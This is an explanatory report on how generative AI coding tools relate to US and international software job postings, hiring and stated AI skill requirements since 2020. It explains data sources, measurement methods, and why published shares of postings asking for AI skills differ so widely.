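# How generative AI tools are changing the skills asked for in software and computing jobs

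## What counts as a skill demand, and where does the evidence come from?

Generative AI tools are programs that produce text, images or computer code from instructions in ordinary language. Software developers adopted them early because much of their work is writing and correcting code. Employers advertise software jobs online in very large numbers. In *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work*, Westby, Modestino and Cheng (2026) analysed about 5.7 million US advertisements for developers from January 2019 to March 2025. Most advertisements list tools and abilities, and many give a number of years of experience. Economists study these advertisements, along with surveys and employment records, for signs that AI is changing what people need to get hired.

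The tools arrived over about four years. In June 2021, GitHub, a company that hosts software projects, released a preview of Copilot, a coding assistant that suggests code while a person writes a program. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and it had 100 million users within two months. GitHub launched Copilot for enterprises in January 2023, according to *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026). That date matters more than the earlier ones for large firms, which often allow only software that their security and purchasing staff have approved. In February 2025, Anthropic released Claude Code, a coding agent that carries out a programming task over many steps with little supervision.

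*Agents on a leash* (2026), from the programmers' question-and-answer site Stack Overflow, reports that 37 percent of the 1,100 developers and other professionals who answered its survey used AI agents at work every day by April 2026, up from 14 percent in 2025. The survey question covered agents for any kind of work, not only coding. A tool cannot explain changes in job advertisements that happened before its release. For example, a change during 2023 may have something to do with ChatGPT or Copilot, but not with Claude Code, which was released later.

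### The job, the advertisement and the person hired

What a job needs, what the employer asks for and what the person hired can do are separate facts, and researchers need different sources to find each of them. Suppose a developer at a bank spends half of each day reading other people's code. The bank advertises for a second developer and lists Java and three years of experience, but doesn't mention reading code. It then hires someone with one year of Java who did well at the interview.

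The standard US source on what a job requires is O\*NET, the Department of Labor's database of occupations. Its staff survey workers and publish ratings of each skill's importance to an occupation (1 to 5) and the level of skill the work requires (0 to 7). In *Extracting O\*NET Features from the NLx Corpus*, Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander (2025) report an average of 71 observations per occupation and updates too infrequent to track change over time. Job advertisements are more current, but employers write them to attract applicants, and they may contain less detail than internal job descriptions. Information about the people hired comes from résumés and online profiles. Lightcast, a labor-market data company, holds profiles of more than a hundred million people as well as a collection of advertisements.

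When economists write about "skill demand", they nearly always mean what employers ask for in job advertisements. Definitions of "skill" vary in breadth. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) limits the term to general human capacities that people develop through education, training or experience and can apply in many occupations. Lightcast counts any attribute that an employer may use to describe a job's requirements. Communication is a skill under both definitions, but PyTorch, a code library for building neural networks, is a skill under Lightcast's and hardly one under the BLS's.

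### Postings, surveys and records

Most of the evidence on skills comes from job postings, which are online advertisements for vacancies. Academic researchers most often use Lightcast's database of postings. The job site Indeed has its own collection, which its research arm, Indeed Hiring Lab, analyzes. The collection combines free and paid postings that employers enter directly with others that Indeed copies from company career pages and elsewhere. The number of postings can differ from the number of vacancies because one posting may cover several openings and may stay online after the employer has filled the job.

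Surveys collect answers directly from employers or workers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys about 121,000 businesses and government agencies for its monthly count of US payroll jobs, and runs a separate survey of openings, hires and departures. These official figures count jobs but don't show whether an employer wants a skill such as Python. Polls of managers and developers provide some of that information, and can also show things that job advertisements don't, such as whether people trust the tools they use. However, who chooses to answer can skew the results. Our World in Data cautions that respondents to Stack Overflow's annual developer survey volunteer to take part and are not a random sample. It also cautions that Stack Overflow changed its main question about AI use in 2026.

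Employment records show what employers went on to do. Revelio Labs, another data company, assembles them from sites such as LinkedIn, where people list their employers, job titles and dates. When a profile gains a new employer, Revelio counts a hire there and a departure from the old firm. *Revelio Public Labor Statistics (RPLS) Methodology* (2025) describes the method, which needs two large corrections. People are slow to update their profiles, especially after a layoff, so Revelio estimates the moves not yet reported. Some occupations also appear online far more than others, so Revelio weights the profiles. If only a quarter of Vermont's nurses have profiles, each one counts as four nurses, while an engineer in California with a 90 percent chance of appearing counts as 1.1. Revelio says its data cover two thirds of all employed people in the United States.

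Raymond and Dillon linked Revelio's work histories to GitHub's list of firms that had bought Copilot. This let them track monthly hiring and departures, by role and seniority, in firms whose purchase dates they knew.

Payroll records are narrower but firmer evidence than job postings. ADP runs payrolls for more than half a million US companies with over 25 million employees, so it has data on who works there and how much they earn, though only in the private sector. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) uses ADP data to chart the number of software developers in each age group at the same set of firms, with November 2022 set to 100. Payroll records include employees' ages, which postings cannot, but they don't list the skills that got those employees the job.

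### How an advertisement becomes data

Here is an invented advertisement, which a firm in Ohio puts on its website on March 3:

> Software Developer, payments team. Two or more years' experience with Python and AWS. You will work with GitHub Copilot and check the code it suggests. Good communication skills.

Two job boards copy the job posting within a week, and the original and both copies come down on April 20. Lightcast's *Job Posting Analytics (JPA) Methodology* describes what would happen to the posting next.

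Lightcast first collects postings, drawing on more than 220,000 current and past sources worldwide. For each site, its engineers write a small program called a spider, which returns regularly and copies anything new. Postings on sites visited daily reach the database within 36 hours. The spiders find all three copies of the Ohio advertisement.

Lightcast then removes duplicates. Each spider skips advertisements it has already taken from the same site. Lightcast then compares job title, company and location across sites, and treats any match within 60 days of the first appearance as the same posting. Removing duplicates eliminates up to 80 percent of what it collects, and reduces the three Ohio copies to one. Because of the 60-day limit, a company that advertised the same job every day for a year, on different sites, would add six postings to the count.

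Lightcast then assigns an occupation using rules written by its staff, or a machine-learning model where no rule fits. "Software Developer" is easy to classify under code 15-1252, the official US category. Other titles are harder to classify. Meisenbacher and colleagues found nine possible occupations for "data analyst" among O\*NET's reported titles.

The database records years of experience only when the employer states them. The Ohio firm asks for at least two. Westby and colleagues class a posting as junior if it requires three years or fewer and as senior if it requires four or more, so they count this one as junior, though it would not be junior under a one-year cutoff. They exclude postings with no stated figure from their main analysis, and report similar results when they estimate the missing years from the rest of the posting.

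The last step matches the text to a skill taxonomy, a fixed list of named skills. Lightcast's has over 34,000 entries. Its software scans for phrases that indicate a skill, uses the surrounding text to resolve ambiguous ones ("AWS" can also mean the American Welding Society), and keeps only matches above a set level of confidence. The average posting yields 13 skills. The Ohio posting would yield Python and Amazon Web Services, which Lightcast would class as specialized skills, and communication, which it would class as a common skill. GitHub Copilot should also register, as a product name. The duty to check Copilot's suggested code is arguably the most interesting part of the advertisement, but the software could easily miss it because the sentence contains no recognized skill name.

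Meisenbacher and colleagues built an open-source alternative that matches skills by meaning instead of by name. One model picks out the sentences that describe a skill. A second compares each sentence with the entries in ESCO, a European taxonomy, and keeps matches with a similarity score of at least 0.87 out of 1. This could in principle catch the sentence about checking code, but it makes its own mistakes. For a coffee-shop advertisement, their companion tool for tasks correctly identified serving hot drinks but wrongly added assigning duties to project personnel.

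Lightcast reclassifies all its postings, old and new, every month. When it added the skill "Generative AI Agents" in January 2025, it could search for that skill in postings from every earlier year. Two studies of postings from the same month may therefore report different figures if they use data downloaded at different times.

A single total for "AI skills" mixes two kinds of demand. AI-building skills are those for making AI systems, such as machine learning or PyTorch. AI-using skills are those for working with AI tools, such as directing a coding agent or checking its output. An employer who asks for PyTorch probably wants a specialist, whereas the Ohio firm whose posting mentions Copilot wants an ordinary developer who can work with an assistant. On October 23, 2026, Lightcast brought its scattered AI skills into one category with 12 subcategories, which helps somewhat in separating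 the two kinds. "Deep Learning" and "Computer Vision and Image Processing" belong mostly to building, and "AI Copilots and Chatbots" mostly to using. "Large Language Models" could be either, since the employer may want someone to build a product on such a model or someone who writes code with its help.

### Counts, shares and indexes

Once coded, the Ohio posting can enter the statistics in several ways. It adds one to the count of new postings in March, and one to the count of active postings in both March and April. It adds only one to each count even if the firm plans to hire three people.

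To calculate a share, suppose Ohio has 200 new developer postings in March. Of these, 180 state years of experience, and 54 of those, including the payments job, require three years or fewer. The junior share is 54 out of 180, or 30 percent. If 20 of the 200 postings name an AI skill, the AI share is 10 percent. A share can change even if the number of jobs in that category doesn't. If employers again post 54 junior jobs a year later but only 81 senior ones, down from 126, the junior share rises to 40 percent.

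A postings index compares the number of live postings with the number on a base date, which is set to 100. Indeed Hiring Lab uses February 1, 2020 as the base date, averages the latest seven days and adjusts for the usual seasonal swings. If Ohio had 250 live developer postings on that date and averages 200 in a week of March, its index is 80 before seasonal adjustment. The payments job is one of the 200 for as long as it stays up. Indeed sorts postings into sectors by job title, so its index for software jobs doesn't measure the experience or skills employers ask for.

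### Separating AI from everything else

All these measures changed for many reasons after 2022, and AI is only one possible cause. To isolate its effect, researchers usually use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a less affected group over the same period.

Suppose junior postings fall from 1,000 to 700 in the year after ChatGPT's release, a drop of 30 percent, while senior postings fall from 1,000 to 900, a drop of 10 percent. Researchers attribute the 10 percent to whatever affected both groups, such as higher borrowing costs, and estimate the juniors' extra loss as the remaining 20 percentage points. They usually work with logarithms, which turn the comparison into a ratio. Dividing 0.70 by 0.90 gives 0.78, so junior postings fell 22 percent relative to senior postings.

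The subtraction works only if the gap between the groups would have stayed the same without ChatGPT, which nobody can observe. If firms short of money always cut beginners first, an ordinary downturn will look like an effect of AI. Westby and colleagues test the assumption by checking whether the gap was already widening before November 2022. They also compare juniors with seniors in other computing occupations and subtract that difference too. In the invented case, if juniors elsewhere in computing had lost 5 points more than seniors, 15 of the 20 points would be specific to software.

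The method also requires deciding who counts as affected. Researchers often use AI exposure, an estimate of how much of a job's work current AI could do or speed up. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) explains that most such measures start with a list of an occupation's tasks, commonly O\*NET's. AI experts or ordinary workers then judge which tasks AI could handle, though some researchers instead compare the tasks with the text of patents. Researchers combine the results into one score, often giving important tasks more weight.

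Suppose a developer's job has four tasks: writing code (40 percent of the weight), testing it (20), agreeing requirements with clients (25) and training colleagues (15). If AI could speed up only the coding and the testing, the job's exposure is 60 percent. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues stress that exposure scores measure what is technically feasible and leave out the costs, laws and habits that determine whether firms adopt a technology and how fast. The score therefore does not mean that 60 percent of developers will lose their jobs, or that any employer has bought the tools. Hiring could also rise in a job with a high score, if cheaper software leads customers to order more of it.

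## How have software job postings and hiring moved since 2020?

In early 2022, US employers advertised more than twice as many software jobs as they had two years earlier. By early 2025, the number of postings had fallen by about two thirds. It has since risen by 10 to 15 percent, depending on the starting week, but remains far below its pre-pandemic level.

These figures come from Indeed's index of software development job postings, which the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis republishes on its data site, FRED, as *Software Development Job Postings on Indeed in the United States*. The peak in the table below comes from The FRED Blog's *Was there a tech-hiring bubble?*, and the last reading comes from Indeed Hiring Lab's monthly labor market snapshot.

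| Date | Software postings index | Source |
|---|---|---|
| February 1, 2020 | 100 | FRED |
| Late February 2022 | more than 200 | The FRED Blog |
| February 7, 2025 | 66.0 | FRED |
| December 5, 2025 | 67.4 | FRED |
| February 27, 2026 | 71.0 | FRED |
| May 1, 2026 | 72.1 | FRED |
| June 30, 2026 | about 73 | Indeed Hiring Lab |

Indeed changed its seasonal adjustment in December 2022 and recalculated all earlier figures, so articles written before then may give different values for the boom.

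### Boom and fall

Job postings of every kind fell when the pandemic began and returned to their earlier level about a year later. Software postings then boomed, outpacing the rest. But The FRED Blog notes that postings for IT operations and helpdesk staff only roughly kept up with the national trend.

Postings then fell just as sharply. Indeed Hiring Lab's *The US Tech Hiring Freeze Continues* (2025) covers a wider group that also includes data, helpdesk and mathematical jobs. Postings for this group fell steeply until the end of 2023 and then edged lower. On July 11, 2025, they were 36 percent below their February 2020 level. Postings for "software engineer", still the most common title, fell 49 percent between early 2020 and early 2025, while those for web developers and for Android, Java, .NET and iOS specialists fell by more than 60 percent. Only 28 of the 149 tech titles with at least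 1,000 postings had grown. Machine learning engineer postings were up 59 percent but still 47 percent below their early 2022 peak.

Other white-collar fields had a milder version of the same cycle. Gergely Orosz, in *Software engineering job openings hit five-year low?* (2025), compared Indeed job postings by sector in February 2025 with their levels five years earlier. Postings were down 34 percent in software development, 19 percent in marketing, 8 percent in sales, and 7 percent in banking and finance. They were up 25 percent in construction and 24 percent in accounting. Besides software development, only banking came close to doubling its postings during the boom.

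### Causes other than AI

According to Indeed Hiring Lab, nearly half of the net decline in tech postings between the peak and July 2025 happened before ChatGPT's release, so AI tools cannot have caused that part of the decline. Postings kept falling fast in the first half of 2023, when few companies had made much use of the technology.

Hiring fell partly because companies that had hired at a record pace in 2021 and 2022 needed fewer new staff afterwards. Some had more developers than they could use. In late 2025, CIO Dive reported that Laura Ullrich, Indeed Hiring Lab's director of economic research, still partly attributed the hiring slowdown to overstaffing after the pandemic.

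Higher interest rates were another reason software postings fell. When borrowing costs almost nothing, investors put more money into young companies that may not make a profit for years, and those companies spend much of it on developers. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, a few weeks after software postings peaked, and rates reached about 5 percent in 2023. Orosz thinks this explains most of the fall, but notes that it doesn't easily explain why Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google also slowed their hiring, since they were highly profitable and didn't depend on cheap money.

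Differences between cities give some support to the view that general economic conditions affected tech hiring. In early 2025, tech postings were 28 percent below their pre-pandemic level in Austin, where other postings were up 11 percent, and 51 percent below it in Boston, where other postings were down 8 percent. Indeed Hiring Lab found that across most large US cities, tech postings held up better where other postings did too. A shock that hit only software would not produce that pattern. San Jose, at the center of generative AI hiring, was an exception, with tech postings holding up better than its weak non-tech postings would predict.

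A third possible cause is the tax treatment of research spending. US firms used to deduct developers' pay from their taxable income in the year they paid it, but a change to Section 174 of the tax code made them spread the deduction over five years. If a startup takes in $1 million, spends all of it on developers and can deduct only a fifth of that in the first year, it owes tax on $800,000 it has already spent. Under the old rule, it would have had no taxable profit. Orosz expects that the change led to some US job losses but rejects it as the main cause, because postings had been falling since 2022, well before the change could affect hiring, and because they fell about as much in Britain and France. In July 2025, Congress restored the immediate deduction for research done in the United States, which may also have played some part in the rebound.

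AEI, a Washington think tank, argued more broadly that AI wasn't responsible because it would have affected industries differently, whereas postings slowed in every sector. This argument is weak because the sectors did differ a great deal, and software fell furthest. The San Francisco Fed's *AI Adoption and Firms’ Job-Posting Behavior* offers better evidence. Firms and industries that had adopted more AI did not cut their postings, which suggests that AI didn't drive the national slowdown. However, a firm could have replaced developer postings with others without changing its total.

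In *Global Labor Market and Workforce Trends* (2026), Indeed Hiring Lab's economists judge that AI tools probably contributed little to the slowdown in tech but may be preventing a full recovery. This is hard to test with postings alone, because nobody can observe how strongly demand would have recovered without AI. A later section covers studies that try to estimate AI's effect.

### The rebound from 2025

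In *AI and Job Postings*, published in July 2026, Indeed Hiring Lab analyzed the recovery starting from the launch of Claude Code in late February 2025. From then until mid-2026, US software postings rose by almost 15 percent while all US postings fell by 7 percent. Software postings were still 27.5 percent below their February 2020 level, while total postings were at about the same level as in February 2020.

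The choice of starting date makes the recovery look somewhat larger. An index of 72.5 after a rise of almost 15 percent implies a starting value of about 63. But the index was at 66 on February 7, less than three weeks before the starting date, and was falling by more than a tenth of a point a day. Measured from February 7, the rise is just under 10 percent. Software postings have regained only about 10 of the well over 130 index points they lost between 2022 and early 2025.

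Software job postings recovered slowly at first. On January 23, 2026, they were only 0.8 percent higher than a year earlier, according to Indeed Hiring Lab's *2025 Q4 US Tech Labor Market Update*. Postings in the other three tech groups fell over the same year, by 10.1 percent in data and analytics, 13.5 percent in IT infrastructure, operations and support, and 14.3 percent in IT systems. Growth in software postings then picked up, and by April 2026 they were 14 percent above their level a year before (Fortune, 2026).

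Indeed Hiring Lab calls the timing of Claude Code's launch and the rebound "a coincidence that cannot be ignored", but accepts that many other things also changed. A launch date is a poor guide to when a tool began to matter. Daily use of AI agents among Stack Overflow's respondents more than doubled between 2025 and April 2026. If agents raised demand for developers, most of the effect should have come in 2026, so they could explain that year's faster growth better than the first months of the recovery.

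Growth in software postings between May 2025 and May 2026 was concentrated in senior and AI roles. Senior roles accounted for 71 percent of the net increase, and jobs with AI in their title accounted for 37 percent. These shares overlap because a posting for a "Senior AI Engineer" counts in both.

Senior roles seem to have taken more than their usual share of the growth. They accounted for 71 percent of it, while TrueUp's *Engineering Job Report* (2026) classes 52 percent of open engineering jobs in April 2026 as senior or above, leaving out directors and vice presidents. The comparison is rough, because TrueUp, a job site that tracks openings at technology companies, may define seniority differently from Indeed. Indeed Hiring Lab concludes that employers want experienced people who can work with AI. Job titles alone don't establish that employers want people who can work with AI, because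 an "AI engineer" may need skills in building AI rather than using it.

### Why exposed jobs fell most and then recovered most

The same Indeed Hiring Lab analysis compares each occupation's AI exposure score with the change in its job postings. From May 2022 to May 2026, postings fell more in the more exposed occupations. From May 2025 to May 2026, the relationship reversed, and the more exposed occupations generally had larger gains. An occupation can gain postings in the final year and still have less than half as many as it had four years earlier. Indeed Hiring Lab suggests that AI may be moving from destroying jobs to creating them.

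Neither comparison controls for other differences between the occupations. Highly exposed occupations are mostly office jobs. Several, including software and banking, boomed in 2021 and 2022, and some depend heavily on investors' money. They might have fallen furthest after the labor market peaked in May 2022 even without ChatGPT, and their decline began before it was released.

The rebound is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Suppose postings for developers go from 200 to 60 and then to 70, while postings for nurses stay at 100 and then rise to 110. Both gained 10 points, but the developers' gain is 17 percent and the nurses' is 10. Occupations whose postings have fallen a long way tend to show large percentage gains when conditions improve, and here those were the ones exposed to AI. Coding agents may have made developers more worth hiring, or employers may have cut too far and been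 making up for it. A plot of exposure against postings would look the same in either case.

### Other countries

Software job postings also fell outside the United States. In February 2025, Orosz found that postings in Canada had followed almost the same curve as those in the United States, and that postings in Britain and France had dropped similarly. Of the countries compared, only Australia had at least as many software postings as in 2020.

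The recovery has been less even across countries. Indeed Hiring Lab tracked software's share of all job postings in six major economies from January 2025 to June 2026. The share rose in most of them, most consistently in the English-speaking ones. Germany and France were exceptions, and in Germany the share kept falling.

A rising share overstates the growth in software postings when total postings are falling. In the United States, software postings rose 15 percent while total postings fell 7 percent, so software's share rose by about 24 percent. Roughly a third of that increase came from the falling total. The share could also overstate growth in Britain, which in February 2026 had the weakest overall postings index of the European countries in Indeed Hiring Lab's charts.

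Indeed Hiring Lab suggests that English-speaking countries may have adopted coding agents earlier. Germany doesn't fit this very well, because a larger share of German workers than of American or British workers reported using AI at least a few times a month in Indeed's 2025 survey. That question covered AI of any kind, so German firms may nevertheless be slow to adopt coding agents.

Total job postings in India were 8.3 percent higher in July 2026 than a year earlier and 84 percent above their pre-pandemic level, according to IANS's *India's job postings rebound in July, ending three-month slide* (2026). But hiring in technology occupations had weakened, and postings for IT infrastructure and support roles were falling.

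### More openings, fewer hires

Growth in engineering job openings has slowed more recently. *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) reports that openings counted by TrueUp grew 29 percent through 2024 and 15 percent through 2025, but only 2.5 percent in the year to November 2026. There were fewer openings that November than there had been in March.

US companies hired about 113,000 software engineers between May 2025 and April 2026, less than half the 2022 peak of 239,000. Hires have fallen every year since that peak. Since January 2024, openings have risen 44 percent while hires have fallen 17 percent, which Rachitsky takes to mean that good engineers are getting harder to recruit.

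Some of the gap between openings and hires may come from differences in the data. TrueUp counts openings worldwide at more than 9,000 technology companies, while the Live Data figures cover only hires in the United States. Of the 64,452 engineering jobs that TrueUp listed in April 2026, 27,010 (42 percent) were in the United States and 9,060 were in India. If companies moved their recruiting abroad, openings could rise worldwide while American hires fell. The companies with the most openings on TrueUp also include the chipmakers Micron, Qualcomm and AMD, whose engineering openings may well include hardware jobs. The hiring data also stop in April 2026, about half a year before the openings data.

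The measures also differ because openings count the jobs open on a given day, while hires count the people taken on over a period. Suppose firms post 100 jobs a month and fill each one in a month. On any day 100 jobs are open, and firms make 100 hires a month. If they later post only 80 jobs a month but take two months to fill each, 160 jobs are open and they make 80 hires a month. Openings have risen 60 percent even though firms are trying to hire fewer people. Longer posting times alone could explain the actual figures only if the average opening stayed up about 73 percent longer than in January 2024.

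In early 2026, the time from posting to hire was rising in many US occupations, according to Indeed Hiring Lab. Firms may be choosier, or may want people who are hard to find. Orosz's newsletter, The Pragmatic Engineer, called the market in the first half of 2026 "weird", based on conversations with more than 50 hiring managers, engineers and engineering leaders. It reported strong demand for people with specific skills and a growing advantage for those with personal contacts. Some employers may also leave postings up with no firm plan to hire, or fill the job internally.

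Hiring is also weak across the wider economy, so the gap isn't unique to software. US job openings reached 7.7 million in October 2026, the most since May 2024, according to official figures reported by Inside INdiana Business (2026). Yet Fortune (2026) reported that LinkedIn's hiring rate in August was more than 20 percent below its pre-pandemic level. Indeed Hiring Lab notes that the number of hires in mid-2026 was close to that of 11 years earlier, although the labor force had grown by nearly 13 million people. SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026) found that hiring by tech companies had stalled at 75 percent of its pre-pandemic level.

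Data from Indeed and TrueUp show the recovery at different times, most likely because they cover different employers. TrueUp's openings grew by 29 percent during 2024, whereas Indeed's software index in February 2025 was 8 percent lower than a year before. Indeed covers all kinds of employers, including banks and hospitals, but may miss many jobs at technology companies. Orosz found 663 Microsoft jobs on Indeed when Microsoft was advertising more than 1,000 with "software" in the description, and he had trouble finding several startups' jobs there. Technology companies may therefore have started recruiting again in 2024 and slowed in 2026, with other employers following about a year behind.

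### How many people work in these jobs

Employment has changed much less than postings. Indeed Hiring Lab reports that the number of people in computer and mathematical occupations in the BLS's household survey fell 2 percent in 2024 but was still 19 percent higher than in 2019. Total US employment grew 2.4 percent over the same five years.

Postings and hires can fall sharply without much effect on employment if fewer people leave their jobs. A firm with 100 developers that loses 15 a year has to hire 15 to stay the same size. If only 8 leave, it has to hire only 8, so its hiring falls by almost half while its staff stays the same size. US workers have been staying in their jobs, and by mid-2026 the share who quit each month had been at or below 2 percent for almost a year. This makes it harder for new graduates and others to enter the field, and for developers to change employers.

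Layoffs rose at first. From April to December 2022, they increased 65.5 percent in the information industry, which includes many software firms, and 26 percent across the economy, according to The FRED Blog. In January 2023, Google announced 12,000 more layoffs and Microsoft 10,000.

The total for computing also combines occupations moving in different directions. The BLS counts computer programmers, who mainly turn other people's designs into code, separately from software developers, who also design the software. In its 2024 survey of employers, Indeed Hiring Lab found recent weakness among programmers and web developers, relative stability among software developers and computer support specialists, and growth among data scientists.

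## How many computing job advertisements ask for AI skills?

Published estimates range from about a tenth of computing advertisements to more than three quarters. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of AI statistics, uses Lightcast data to estimate that 13.2 percent of postings in the US information sector required AI skills in 2025. A later section covers a rise from 10.5 to 13.1 percent in Lightcast's developer postings. On Indeed, over 47 percent of US software development postings mentioned AI in April 2026, according to Burleigh (2026) in *Indeed chief economist says the sectors most exposed to AI are seeing...* The highest figure, 78 percent, comes from *ICT in Motion* (2025), a report on information and communication technology by the AI Workforce Consortium, a group of ten companies that includes Cisco, Google, Microsoft and Indeed.

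All of these figures could be right, because they count different things.

### How the definition changes the share

Suppose employers post 100 computing advertisements for five kinds of job. Some require AI-building skills, such as PyTorch, and others require AI-using skills, such as directing a coding agent. Some mention AI as part of the work but require no skill in it ("you will sit with our AI team"). Others mention AI only in boilerplate, the standard text a company puts in all its advertisements ("we are an AI-first company", or a notice that software screens applications). For simplicity, each advertisement goes in only one column.

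| Job role | Ads | Require AI-building skills | Require AI-using skills | Mention AI in the work only | Mention AI in boilerplate only | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developer | 50 | 2 | 7 | 5 | 8 | 28 |
| IT support technician | 20 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 13 |
| Data analyst | 15 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Web developer | 10 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Machine learning engineer | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
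| All | 100 | 8 | 12 | 10 | 15 | 55 |

Counting every computing job advertisement that mentions AI gives a share of 45 percent. Excluding boilerplate lowers the share to 30 percent, and counting only advertisements that require an AI skill lowers it to 20 percent. That 20 percent is made up of 8 percent of all advertisements that ask for people who can build AI and 12 percent that ask for people who can use it. The first group is more relevant to someone planning a machine learning degree, and the second to an ordinary developer.

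The share is much higher if the researcher counts job roles instead of advertisements. Suppose a role "includes AI skills" when more than 10 percent of its advertisements require them. Software developers (18 percent), data analysts and web developers (20 percent each), and machine learning engineers (100 percent) qualify, but IT support (5 percent) does not. Four of the five roles, or 80 percent, then include AI skills, although 80 of the 100 advertisements don't require any. The share also depends on the cutoff. At 25 percent, only machine learning engineers would qualify, and the share of roles would drop to 20 percent.

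### What Indeed counts

Indeed's AI Tracker counts a posting if its text contains any term from a list of AI keywords, such as "machine learning", "large language models" or "ChatGPT". This method would count 45 percent of the postings in the invented set. The list also includes "data science", so a posting for a data scientist can qualify even if the job involves only conventional statistics. This helps explain why data and analytics had the highest share of any sector in December 2025, at 45 percent.

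The 47 percent for software is a surprisingly large jump from December 2025, when its share was at least 20 percent but lower than the 45 percent in data and analytics. Between then and April 2026, the share for all US postings rose 29 percent, from 4.2 to 5.4 percent, according to Indeed Hiring Lab's *US Labor Market Snapshot* (2026). Software's share could have grown at the same rate, from about 37 percent. AI mentions may instead have spread faster in software than elsewhere, or the 47 percent may come from a broader list of keywords. Burleigh doesn't define a mention, but takes the figure to suggest that growth is concentrated in jobs that require working with AI, which a count of mentions can't establish.

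Indeed Hiring Lab studied what employers mean when they mention AI in job postings. It searched several hundred thousand US postings from July 2024 to June 2025 for 591 keywords and extracted the words around each match. A computer model sorted these passages into 27 themes, which the researchers merged into five categories, and each posting went into the category that fitted it best. In 52 percent of the postings that mentioned AI, the main theme was developing AI or using it directly. In about 14 percent it was AI tools for recruiting. About a quarter fitted no category, often because the employer gave little idea of how the job would involve AI, as in a posting that invited applicants to join "the next great AI growth story".

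Empty mentions of AI and recruiting notices are more common in other fields than in software. In food preparation, 95 percent of the postings that mentioned AI did so in connection with recruiting, whereas software, IT systems and data postings ranked highest for developing or using AI. Boilerplate therefore probably inflates the share for all jobs more than the share for software, so this study is not a reason to halve the 47 percent for software.

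The study can't separate AI-building from AI-using skills either, because its largest category combines them. Employers' wording often doesn't make the difference clear. Nearly 74 percent of the postings used the bare term "AI", and only 2 percent named ChatGPT. Indeed economist Cory Stahle told Axios that a lot of employers "don't necessarily know what they want to do with AI", as quoted by Ticong (2026) in *AI Is Becoming a Default Job Requirement, Indeed Report Finds*. That article's title is an exaggeration, since 4.2 percent of all postings in the Indeed data behind it mentioned AI.

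### How a law tripled the share in Ontario

In Ontario, boilerplate has driven up the share of job advertisements that mention AI. Since January 2026, employers in the province with at least 25 employees have had to disclose in public job advertisements whether they use AI to screen, assess or select applicants. Indeed Hiring Lab found that the share of Ontario postings containing AI terms rose from 9 percent in October 2025 to 28 percent in May 2026. The share began climbing faster before the rule took effect, as employers prepared for it.

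The increase reached jobs that have little to do with AI. In Ontario, mentions rose in all 48 occupations that Indeed tracked, with a median increase of 18 percentage points (Wilson, 2026). Increases were above average in retail and pharmacy but small in dental and veterinary services. Indeed's economists suggest that employer size may explain some of this difference, because small businesses are exempt. Large retailers had to comply, and they also began including the notices in their postings in other provinces. This helped raise the share in the rest of Canada from 4 to 12 percent. The average in nine other advanced economies, including the United States, was 7 percent in May.

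Keyword counts can overstate demand for AI skills because they include job advertisements that mention AI only to disclose the employer's screening software. A pharmacy may add this disclosure without changing the skills it wants from a pharmacist. By this measure, Canada would now seem to have pulled far ahead of other countries in its demand for AI skills.

### What Lightcast counts

The AI Index counts a posting as an AI job if it lists at least one AI skill in Lightcast's taxonomy, as Our World in Data's *Share of artificial intelligence jobs among all job postings* (2026) explains. This method comes closer to counting requirements, which would give 20 percent in the invented set. Some boilerplate may still be counted, because "artificial intelligence" is one of the skill groups. It was also the most common group in 2025, appearing in 1.7 percent of all US postings, compared with 1.0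 percent for machine learning. That year, 2.56 percent of US postings listed at least one AI skill.

Indeed's 4.2 percent for December 2025 is higher partly because Indeed counts looser mentions. Lightcast's figure also covers a whole year in which the share was rising, while Indeed's covers only the end of it.

The 13.2 percent for the information sector covers all occupations in that industry, including accountants and salespeople as well as developers. The industry includes publishers and telephone companies as well as software firms. A developer's job at a bank falls under finance and insurance, where the share was 5.3 percent. The information sector's figure is close to the 13.1 percent for Lightcast's developer postings largely by coincidence.

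### Where the 78 percent comes from

The AI Workforce Consortium studied 50 job roles in the G7 countries, using postings from July 2024 to June 2025. For each role, it calculated the share of postings that explicitly required AI skills, then assigned the role to one of five levels. The number of roles at each level is a count of the Consortium's ratings.

| Level | Share of the role's postings requiring AI skills | Number of roles | Examples |
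|---|---|---|---|
| Immaterial | 10 percent or less | 11 | Network engineer, IT support technician |
| Initial | Over 10, up to 25 percent | 26 | Software developer, software engineer |
| Significant | Over 25, up to 50 percent | 6 | Senior software engineer, data engineer |
| Established | Over 50, up to 70 percent | 0 | None |
| Core | Over 70 percent | 7 | AI/ML engineer, data scientist |

According to a footnote, 78 percent is the share of roles in which more than 10 percent of postings require AI skills. This covers 39 of the 50 roles, all those above the "immaterial" level. A role can be counted even if almost nine in ten of its postings require no AI skills.

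Cisco's press release for the study, *AI Workforce Consortium Finds 78% of ICT Roles Now Include AI Technical Skills* (2025), correctly refers to job roles but leaves out the 10 percent cutoff. Kerravala's *78% of ICT Job Postings in G7 Countries Expect AI Skills* (2025), published three weeks later, wrongly applies the figure to job postings. The Consortium's range for software developers is 10 to 25 percent of postings, so applying the 78 percent figure to them overstates demand at least threefold.

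The five levels also allow a rough estimate of the share of postings that require AI skills. If all 50 roles had the same number of postings, the share would be 18 percent with every role at the bottom of its range and 35 percent with every role at the top. The actual share depends on how many postings each role had, but the Consortium ranks the most advertised roles without giving the numbers. It may be below 18 percent, because the Consortium's chart of Lightcast data on AI skills in ICT postings across the G7 has a scale that ends at 16 percent.

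Even as a share of roles, the 78 percent depends on which roles the Consortium chose. Its members picked roles partly for their importance to the members' own AI workforce plans, and five of the seven "core" roles have AI in their name. Ten of the 50 are support roles such as financial analyst and legal counsel, although the press release wrongly calls them all ICT roles. Of the 40 ICT roles, 33 (82.5 percent) pass the cutoff. The Consortium rated AI skills immaterial for the other seven, yet it describes AI as becoming "a core competency required across all ICT roles".

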